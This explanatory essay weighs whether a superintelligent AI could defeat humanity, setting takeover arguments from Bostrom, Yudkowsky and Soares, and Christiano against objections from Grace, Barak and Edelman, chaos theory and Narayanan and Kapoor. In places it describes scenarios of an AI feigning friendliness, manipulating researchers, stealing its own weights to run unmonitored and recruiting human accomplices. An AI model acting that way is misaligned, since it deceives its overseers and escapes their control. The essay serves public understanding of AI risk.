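# Would advanced AI win a conflict with humanity, and would its need for human helpers make a difference?

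## What would it mean for an AI to win a conflict with humanity?

"Superintelligence" usually means an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, including planning, persuasion and research. No company has announced one. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe rest on the premise that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, even if it started out only as software on a company's servers.

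AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, describes how an AI might behave depending on its strength relative to humanity. A weak AI might just obey people, one roughly as powerful as humanity might trade with them, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. The site argues by analogy, as much of this debate does, that such an AI could succeed for much the same reason that humans would beat the world's chimpanzees if the chimpanzees banded together, even though chimpanzees are physically stronger.

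### Where the idea comes from

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said that once machines could think, he expected them to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The comparison was loose because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out, the machines in the novel never take control.

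The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave a reason why the machines' lead might grow. A machine that far outdid the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). He did not discuss what would happen if it were not docile.

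The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of humans could come to depend on a superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He listed the abilities, from hacking to persuasion, that would put a superintelligence in that position. He called the position a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete domination of the world.

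Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, took Bostrom seriously but doubted that an AI would get that far without a very fast jump in capability. In an online reading group, under the post *Superintelligence 7* by KatjaGrace (2014), he agreed that such a jump could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he expected the world to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. His view in 2026 is much more pessimistic.

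Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the claim that AI would win its most confident form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that they compare humanity's position to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". They do not claim to know how the AI would win. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains their reasoning with the chess program Stockfish, which anyone can predict will beat a human player even though nobody can predict its moves. According to an account of the book in The Spectator, they concede that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first.

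### What counts as winning

In most of this literature, winning means takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as seizing effectively all power, and excludes power that AIs gain through deals with people that the AIs largely honour. This exclusion is sensible, because an AI that grew rich and influential through honest dealing might change the world a great deal without having defeated anyone.

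A decisive strategic advantage would make takeover possible, whether humans or an AI held it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect that the first actor to build superintelligence, perhaps a state, would gain this advantage over everyone else. They assume that the builders will keep the system under control, but if the builders lost control, the AI would hold the advantage instead.

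How large a lead an AI would need depends on what it is up against. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the AI and its opponents, counting any AI tools those opponents use. The same superintelligence would have a much larger gap over people without AI tools than over people with AI systems nearly as capable as itself. The resource advantage is whatever one side has more of apart from ability, such as people, weapons, territory, factories and electricity. It can offset the capability gap, and at the outset humanity holds almost all of these resources.

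An AI without a body would need people to carry out some physical tasks. An accomplice is a person who acts for an AI against other people's interests, knowingly or not. For example, a warehouse worker might ship a parcel for a client known only by email. If the client is a rogue AI (one acting against its developers' wishes and outside their control) and the parcel is part of its plan, the worker is an accomplice.

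Whether an AI could win a conflict with humanity is a separate question from whether it would try to, and only the first is at issue here. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, separates the two by supposing that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity for some "weird reason", and then asking how things would go. Karnofsky starts there because few things on Earth could end civilisation if they tried, and anyone who accepts that AI might be one of them has grounds for concern before hearing any theory of its motives. Safety researchers divide their work along a similar line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the capabilities that would let a system undermine human control from its propensity to use them.

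### Loss of control, collapse and extinction

Discussions of AI "doom" often conflate three outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Lasting loss of control has the most settled definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This could happen without killing people; *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. It could also happen without a fight, since people might cede control gradually. It counts as takeover only if the AIs gain control against human wishes.

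Civilisation can collapse without anyone winning. In a collapse, power grids, supply chains and governments stop working, a great many people die, and the survivors may or may not rebuild. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, with no AI gaining it. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would have caused a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage.

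An AI could win a conflict with humanity without causing extinction. Suppose AI systems come to run most of the world's power grids, ports, payment networks and armed drones because they do it better and more cheaply than people. One night they lock out the human operators and announce that food, electricity and medicine will keep flowing as long as nobody attacks the data centres. A few army units attack anyway, and the drones stop them. Daily life then resumes, and people go to work, raise children and elect town councils. Almost everyone is still alive, but humanity has lost because no vote, strike or military order can change what the AIs build or how much of the planet they use for it, and no later generation will get another chance.

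Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a weak motive to spare people might be enough. If AIs do take over, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. In takeovers without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which brings the expected death toll across all takeovers to around half of humanity. He also suspects that weaker AIs would kill more people than stronger ones, because they would find it harder to secure a takeover while leaving their opponents alive.

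Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He had guessed a chance of about 85% that AIs would care about people even a little, but one reader who replied to Redwood Research put it at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader argued that if developers had managed to instil real concern for humans, the takeover would probably not have happened. In the replies to the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter similarly disputed the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths, putting it nearer 50% than 99%. The question of who would win does not depend on settling this dispute. The US research organisation RAND has gathered evidence that an AI would struggle to kill everyone, but this does not show that it would struggle to take control, because extinction is a more demanding goal than takeover.

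### The two sides

A conflict between AI and humanity could involve many players. The AI side might be one system, many copies of one system, or several systems from different developers. Copies of a single model would find it easiest to cooperate, at least if they share a goal. Different systems would need to find a shared reason to cooperate. Karnofsky reasons that if AIs coordinate with each other against people, spreading AI among many companies and governments creates no useful balance of power. His argument depends on different systems coordinating in this way. Kraus doubts that they would, because by the time a superintelligence appears there may be billions of other highly competent AI agents, and the methods that keep them loyal might prevent widespread collusion even if those methods are imperfect.

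The defenders (the people and institutions that oppose the AI, along with their own AI tools) may be no more united. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a November 2026 lecture in which Christiano said that a system trying to undermine human control could act "to recruit human allies or to play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government then took drastic steps to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was the problem or the government was abusing its power. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Daniel Kokotajlo said that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them.

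### AI in late 2026, and who is worried

By late 2026 the strongest AI models work as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps without supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have progressed even faster in mathematics. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. Researchers have also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach OpenAI's internal code. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that the systems available then could not cause humanity to lose control, although over the preceding year models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight. Much of what alarms Christiano has happened in the ten months since that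 report.

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that Donald Trump, if he wanted to stop them, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. His definition does not require anyone to die. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would, but called the situation terrible even if they did not, because it would end human self-determination. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

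A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. These figures also depend on whether a superintelligence arrives and whether it turns against people, so none of them is the probability that an AI would win a conflict. On that narrower question, he said that against systems much better than humans at almost everything, people would have "very little chance of competing with them or controlling them".

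Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, also warns of a race towards "huge dangers" in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world is much closer to real danger than it was in 2023, though he allows that his concerns could prove moot. Axios lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe from Amodei (10 to 25%), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20%) and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (99.99%). Hinton says that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

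Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on 12 October, he said an AI takeover of the world was science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). LeCun said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer, describes superintelligence as a science-fiction term and considers it very harmful for such talk to dominate public debate (interview with Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

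These are mostly doubts about whether a superintelligence is coming, or coming soon, and they leave open what would happen if one came. LeCun has made other arguments that address that question, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) extracted from a podcast interview. He argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single actor keeps a decisive advantage for long, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from the same podcast. The two camps disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. The dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, rested on questions such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could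 recover from a failure. Kraus argues that even a superhuman AI that turned against people might fail, because intelligence is not the same as power.

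## Why would greater intelligence decide the outcome?

The case that a superintelligence would win has four steps, which AISafety.info gives in compressed form:

1. Intelligence gives power. "Intelligence" here covers any trait that helps someone make effective decisions, so good judgement of character counts as well as skill at puzzles.
2. The real world offers an enormous number of possible strategies, most of which nobody has tried.
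3. Whoever searches those strategies better will find winning plans that the opponent does not see coming.
4. The more capable side therefore wins.

Greater intelligence helps only where there is room to do better than people already do, so it would not decide the outcome in a simple enough world. Anyone can learn perfect play at noughts and crosses in an afternoon, for example, and after that even a superintelligence could only draw against them. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts calls this room "headroom" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace guesses that there is plenty of it in the areas that matter, but regards the question as open.

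Grace also objects to the last step, which assumes that a lead in intelligence will eventually outweigh any lead in money, allies, social standing or trust. Grace knows of no reason to believe this. A general with the better plan can still lose to a much bigger army. The conclusion holds only if the capability gap is large enough to outweigh humanity's resource advantage.

### Chimpanzees and chess champions

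Comparing humans with chimpanzees supports the claim that intelligence gives power. AISafety.info argues that people would win a conflict with chimpanzees even if there were equal numbers of each. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with a parable, which Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) quotes at length. Several gods are playing a game on Earth two million years ago, each sponsoring a family of species, and the god of the early humans announces that it has nearly won. The others are baffled, since its apes have no armour, claws or poison. The god of the redwoods cannot see which part of an ape's metabolism will make the rocket fuel, and objects, "You can't just think your way into orbit." Humans did reach orbit, by using their brains to make what their bodies lacked. Someone who doubts that software could be a threat because it has no weapons may be making the same mistake as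 the redwood god.

The chess comparison works as well with a human champion as with Stockfish. An amateur cannot predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, because anyone who could do so reliably would play as well as he does. But anyone can predict that Carlsen will win. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares call predicting the outcome an "easy call" and predicting how it comes about a "hard call".

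In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings can be used to predict their results. If an opponent is rated D points higher than a player, the player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives ratings of about 1800 for a strong club player, 2882 for Carlsen at his peak and above 3600 for the best chess programs. At those ratings, the club player can expect about one point from every 500 games against Carlsen. Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from every 100 games against the best programs, although this figure is rough because people and programs mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions.

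These predictions rest on a long record of games, but there is no such record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence. Chess also suits the stronger player unusually well. Both sides start with the same pieces, both can see the whole board, and neither can switch the other off. Even a much stronger player begins to lose games when they start with enough pieces missing.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

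Bostrom made the first step of the argument more specific by naming the six abilities that would matter most to an AI that wanted to take over, which he called cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from the 2014 reading group on his book, summarises what an AI could do with each. An AI with only some of these abilities could use them to acquire the rest.

| Ability | Use in a takeover | Example of how it could lead to another |
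|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Giving itself social skills that it lacks |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Choosing which ability to build up next without attracting notice |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | Talking researchers into granting it more computing power |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Copying a rival developer's unpublished AI research |
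| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport | Designing faster chips to run on |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover | Hiring experts and renting data centres |

In Bostrom's scenario, an AI first helps its developers improve it. It gradually takes over most of that work and develops whichever superpowers it was missing. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts in the open, perhaps starting by killing people so that they cannot resist.

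He called an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. If an AI could out-plan everyone else on Earth put together, its victory would not be surprising. It is harder to say whether an AI could reach that level from a much more modest start while people were watching.

Readers of *Superintelligence 8* debated the example of an AI that is superhuman only at trading shares. One feared that it could gather trillions of dollars and spend them on research into more general AI. Another replied that people would close the stock markets before letting a single trader become that dominant, and would make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper. That is plausible if the AI wins conspicuously in one market, but such measures would be less help against an AI that spread its gains over thousands of accounts and stopped short of causing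 alarm.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over…* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that these abilities would put an AI in charge. They argue that hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the skills of engineers, scientists and middle managers, who rarely run countries. Intelligence amplification might stall, because an AI that needs more hardware to improve cannot keep improving just by rewriting its own code. On social manipulation, they point out that being far more intelligent than a dog does not help a person much in persuading it to give up a bone.

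Events since 2022 have weakened some of this. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so it is already helping to improve AI, although it still needs enormous amounts of hardware. The point about the dog looks weaker too, because people, unlike dogs, follow arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI can beat debate champions at persuasion.

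### "We'd Lose"

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the general argument to a war between humanity and a superintelligence in chapter 6 of their book. The online supplement to the chapter, *We'd Lose*, lists the questions the chapter addresses, including how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive lead in technology.

Kraus reports that they give several reasons for expecting humanity to lose. A superintelligence could draw on areas of science that people do not yet understand, so its opponents could not prepare for what it would do. It could remember far more than a person, copy itself in minutes and avoid some irrational habits of human thought. It could also think much faster, because the switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire. If it thought a thousand times faster than a person, it would do almost three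 years of thinking every day.

Faster thinking would not speed up every part of research, because cells take time to grow and factories take time to build. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would rely on simulations, learn more from existing data, and design its technology with enough margin for error to work despite gaps in its knowledge. They say it would also use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like a microscopic factory that copies itself, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

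Such factories appear in the story the book uses to illustrate the threat. An AI called Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and runs an unmonitored copy of itself. It gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, and only afterwards improves itself into a full superintelligence. The authors think that even an AI about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius would beat humanity, because it could make many copies of itself at once, while a human takes some 20 years to grow up.

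Kraus reads the story as a list of places where people could have stopped Sable. For example, the company could have guarded the weights better, and the laboratories could have better secured their equipment. Kraus also finds it implausible that a company would do no real safety testing on an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics, or that the world would have no meaningful AI regulation by then. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis appeared in November 2026, and by then the leading developers were testing their models for dangerous behaviour and the European Union had its AI Act. Kraus was right that the world would be less careless than the one in the book, but that doesn't show it is careful enough.

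### Does the more intelligent side usually win?

Most contests between more and less intelligent creatures are unlike the one between humans and chimpanzees. Grace observes that elephants are far cleverer than gnats but have no power over them. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a related problem from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had stressed that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. He asked what would follow if a superintelligence were to people as an elephant is to a mouse.

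The parable of the gods contains a reply. One god protests that brains have not been much of an advantage in billions of years of play, which is true until humans come along. If intelligence becomes a huge advantage only above some threshold, the elephants and gnats are weak evidence, since both are below it. But humans have already crossed that threshold, so the argument works only if there is another one above us, or at least if the advantage keeps growing. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls it a "genuinely open question" whether a similar divide separates people from future AI, and finds no good reason to be 90% confident that one does.

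Differences in intelligence among people also seem to matter less than the argument suggests. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have major influence in the world.

Grace thinks that humans differ enough in ability, at least in chess, for comparisons between them to be informative. About 2,000 Elo points separate the best human players from the worst. By rough estimates, an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points better than a player who moves at random, so the range among humans is wide even compared with the gap between amateur play and no skill at all.

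A better answer is that IQ tests measure only part of what the argument means by intelligence. Someone who scores 150 but cannot win allies or judge when to act is not especially intelligent in the sense of making effective decisions. This defends the first step of the argument, but if intelligence is whatever makes decisions effective, it gives power almost by definition. It is then an open question whether AI systems that excel at mathematics and programming will also excel at gaining allies and choosing the right moment. A system that excelled only at the first two would not be superintelligent as most of this literature defines the term.

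Grace also points to corporations. A large company can do far more than any individual, it seeks power, and its goals do not match everyone else's. Companies cause plenty of trouble, yet people have kept them more or less under control. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because a company's employees can refuse orders, leak documents or leave, whereas copies of a single AI might do none of these things.

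### Culture and numbers

The comparison with chimpanzees may also overstate the role of intelligence. Scientific American's *What Made Us Unique* describes an emerging consensus that human achievements come mainly from people's ability to learn from each other and to build on shared knowledge over generations. Grace illustrates this with Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, and hardly any of that ability is due to his own intelligence.

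Barak and Edelman use history to make the same point. Since the scientific revolution, the world economy has grown roughly 10,000-fold, though the human brain has not improved. Newton outdid Archimedes because he was born later and had more to build on, and he need not have been any cleverer.

A reader of *Superintelligence 8* objected that humans had spread across the planet in the Stone Age, while chimpanzees had not. That suggests an advantage older than modern culture. Another reader replied that stone tools, clothing and fire were enough to make that spread possible, and that the enormous rise in human abilities over the past 20,000 years came from accumulated culture, since intelligence hardly changed in that time.

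If the cultural explanation is right, an AI slightly cleverer than the cleverest human should not worry people much. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, reputedly one of the most brilliant scientists ever, working on it. Grace concludes that people confuse what one mind can do with what 100,000 can when they expect a somewhat superhuman AI to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

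This is a good objection to the idea that a single clever machine could outdo civilisation soon after it is switched on. It is much less reassuring about AI in general, because AI systems also inherit human culture, through training on a large part of everything people have written. Barak and Edelman estimated in 2022 that a worker takes in about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, and that future systems would train on about a trillion. That is about 500,000 years of a worker's reading, although their essay gives the figure as five million. Grace's own best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people both at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with each other. If so, they could be in an even stronger position than the simple comparison of brains suggests.

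Some knowledge never gets written down. A factory's owner benefits from the know-how of everyone who designed it, even if nobody could explain all of it, but an AI that had only read about factories would not. Numbers also matter, because an AI would need to match the work of a whole society, not just its best scientist. Cold Takes argues that AI systems could do this by running in huge numbers, even if each were no smarter than a person.

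### Chaos

However intelligent an AI is, there are things that it cannot predict. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, use chaos theory to find some of them. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial error is δ₀ and it grows as δ₀e^(λt), it will reach the size Δ at which the forecast becomes useless after a time

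T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, which severely limits what better measurement can achieve. If errors in a system double every day, measurements that are a thousand times more precise extend the horizon by only ten days, and measurements that are a million times more precise extend it by only 20. Quantum mechanics also limits the precision of any measurement, so no amount of intelligence can extend the horizon indefinitely. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

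Human brains may be partly chaotic too. Individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person, because it could not always foresee how that person would respond to what it said.

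The most common reply is that power comes more from steering events than from predicting them. One reader of the essay pointed out that people cope with the weather by building things that work in any weather. A skilled pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it in the parts of the table where the next shot is manageable. An AI could likewise choose plans that do not depend on unreliable predictions, and adjust them along the way.

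Another reader noted that an AI can steer a chaotic system only while it stays in contact with it, and that opponents who react faster can undo what it does. If an AI had to keep nudging someone to control them, a week in the countryside without a phone might end its control.

Chaos also hampers the defenders as much as it does the AI. To win, an AI only has to keep judging the next move better than its opponents do, which doesn't require foreseeing the distant future. A third reader argued that an AI able to do the work of ten trillion unusually bright people, each thinking at 100 times human speed, would be far more capable than humanity even though it could not forecast the weather a year ahead. Chaos does rule out the kind of plot seen in films, in which a mastermind has foreseen years in advance exactly what everyone will do.

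### Long-range planning

More broadly, Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage to shrink as plans get longer, though they accept that it will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. Elaborate calculation can greatly improve a forecast for next week, but far enough ahead the world becomes so unpredictable that sophisticated methods do no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence would therefore help least with a plan like a takeover that unfolded over years and involved millions of people.

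Barak and Edelman therefore think it is a mistake to compare an AI with unaided people, because the defenders will have AI tools too. These tools can be excellent at short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, without having long-term goals. Barak and Edelman ask us to imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If AI's advantage lies mostly in engineering, both firms have it, and the second gains little from having an AI chief executive.

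Barak and Edelman cite as evidence the cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Members of parliament had scored only 0.7 above it, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85, although those executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended on raw processing power, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the average.

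These figures are weak evidence. A test taken by young recruits measures only one part of what makes a leader effective, and experience, contacts and luck also affect who leads a company. The data even weakly support the opposite conclusion, since the average score of chief executives rises with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest size category.

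An AI could also prepare for the distant future without being able to predict it. Money, computing power and better technology are useful in almost any future, so an AI could pursue them for years before knowing what it would need them for. One reader of the essay pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that none would. Another disputed that science is short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton proposed an approach to the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone could tell whether it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman eventually used it to prove the conjecture.

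The defenders' AI tools might also leave people with little to contribute. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program could beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the next big improvement in chess programs, presumably because the humans no longer added anything. Chess is a short-term task by their definition, so this does not refute their argument, but it does show that a human can stop being useful to a team once the program is good enough.

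Part of their argument concerned training, and recent progress has weakened it. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. If each step carries a 5% risk of a dead end, the AI will get through 20 steps about 36% of the time but through 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time, so on long tasks it rarely receives a reward to learn from. In 2022 the method had achieved little outside games. Developers now use it to train the agents that finish day-long software jobs. These jobs are still far shorter than a plan that takes a decade, and programmers can test whether software works in a way that nobody can test a plan for world domination. Nobody has yet properly tested the claim that intelligence brings small returns over many years.

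### Ability and power

The last objection is that AI could become extremely capable without automatically becoming powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without taking control of it. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think that people working with AI will have plenty of it. They also think that institutions, incentives and regulation can keep an AI's capability from turning into power, whereas believers in superintelligence, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, tend to treat more capable AI as more powerful AI. Kapoor argued in a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode that even a very capable system needs people and institutions to make certain choices before it can wield power in the real world.

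Grace describes a scenario in which AI systems would own no property, cast no votes and receive no wages. The companies that owned them would keep the profits from their work, and most people would be suspicious of the AI systems. Such systems might be brilliant and still gain very little power over time. But Grace thinks people might willingly give them power, because they would be very persuasive speakers.

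Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, says that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. Recent results suggest this is true of persuasion, although winning an argument is easier than persuading someone to act against their own interests.

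The distinction between ability and power holds even if those predictions are wrong. A superintelligence on a sealed computer, with nobody to talk to and nothing to control, would have no power. But people build AI systems to use them, and are already giving them access to code, money and customers. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* argues that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China will overcome obstacles that might otherwise slow AI's spread. Every company that lets an AI run more of its business because its competitors are doing the same narrows the gap between ability and power that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

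## Could AI systems win by numbers and speed without being smarter than people?

Karnofsky argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. In the Cold Takes essay, he compares them to highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the internet. If their population rivalled Earth's and was growing fast, people on Earth would have good reason to worry, even if none of the attackers was a genius.

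### Counting the copies

Training an AI model takes far more computation than running a copy of it, so once a developer has finished training, it can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky estimates how many using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster. He supposes that around 2036 someone trains a model that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. In his scenario, training takes 10^30 operations, and each copy needs 10^14 operations a second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

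That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The hardware might run even more copies, because training usually takes months. A cluster that finished this training run in four months could run about 950 million copies at the same time.

No known training run has come close to 10^30 operations. The largest known by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 operations, one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. But running a model also takes much less computing power than he assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and that a person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens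 in an eight-hour day, or about eight a second. The table repeats Karnofsky's calculation for a copy of GPT-5 that thinks at this speed.

| | Karnofsky's assumptions | Figures for 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train the model | 10^30 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Operations per second to run one copy | 10^14 | 8 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^12 |
| Total running time, in seconds | 10^16 | 10^14 to 6 × 10^14 |
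| Copies that could run for a year | about 300 million | about 3 to 19 million |

The newer result is very rough. It combines the computation used to train one company's model with the computation needed to run another's, and it assumes that chips are as efficient when running copies as when training, though they are usually less so. A token from GPT-5 may also be worth less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to a million tokens, while an hour of human thought amounts to about 30,000. By that standard, the same computation would supply the equivalent of only 100,000 to 6 million people working around the clock.

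These numbers are growing quickly. The computation used to train leading language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a training run would reach 10^30 operations in about 2030. Companies can also run copies on chips they did not use for training. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million.

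Li and Bye (2026) made a similar estimate for the whole industry in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They calculated the number of AI chips that manufacturers could build with the specialised memory due to ship from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models, which would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run about 1.9 billion agents. This is already the scale Karnofsky had in mind, though no single developer would control all the chips.

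All these estimates count workers only for tasks that AI can already do, and current systems cannot do everything a remote worker can. The first systems that can might be scarce, because today's models often do their best work by reasoning at length, and matching a top expert might at first take a lot of computation. The scarcity would probably be brief, since the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

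### What copies have that people lack

A copy of an AI system can work 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees. It can also think faster than a person. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Amodei quoted in *Counting AGIs*, predicts millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human speed with just 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people. They could also finish sooner than 50 million people, because each could think through a year's worth of planning in about a week.

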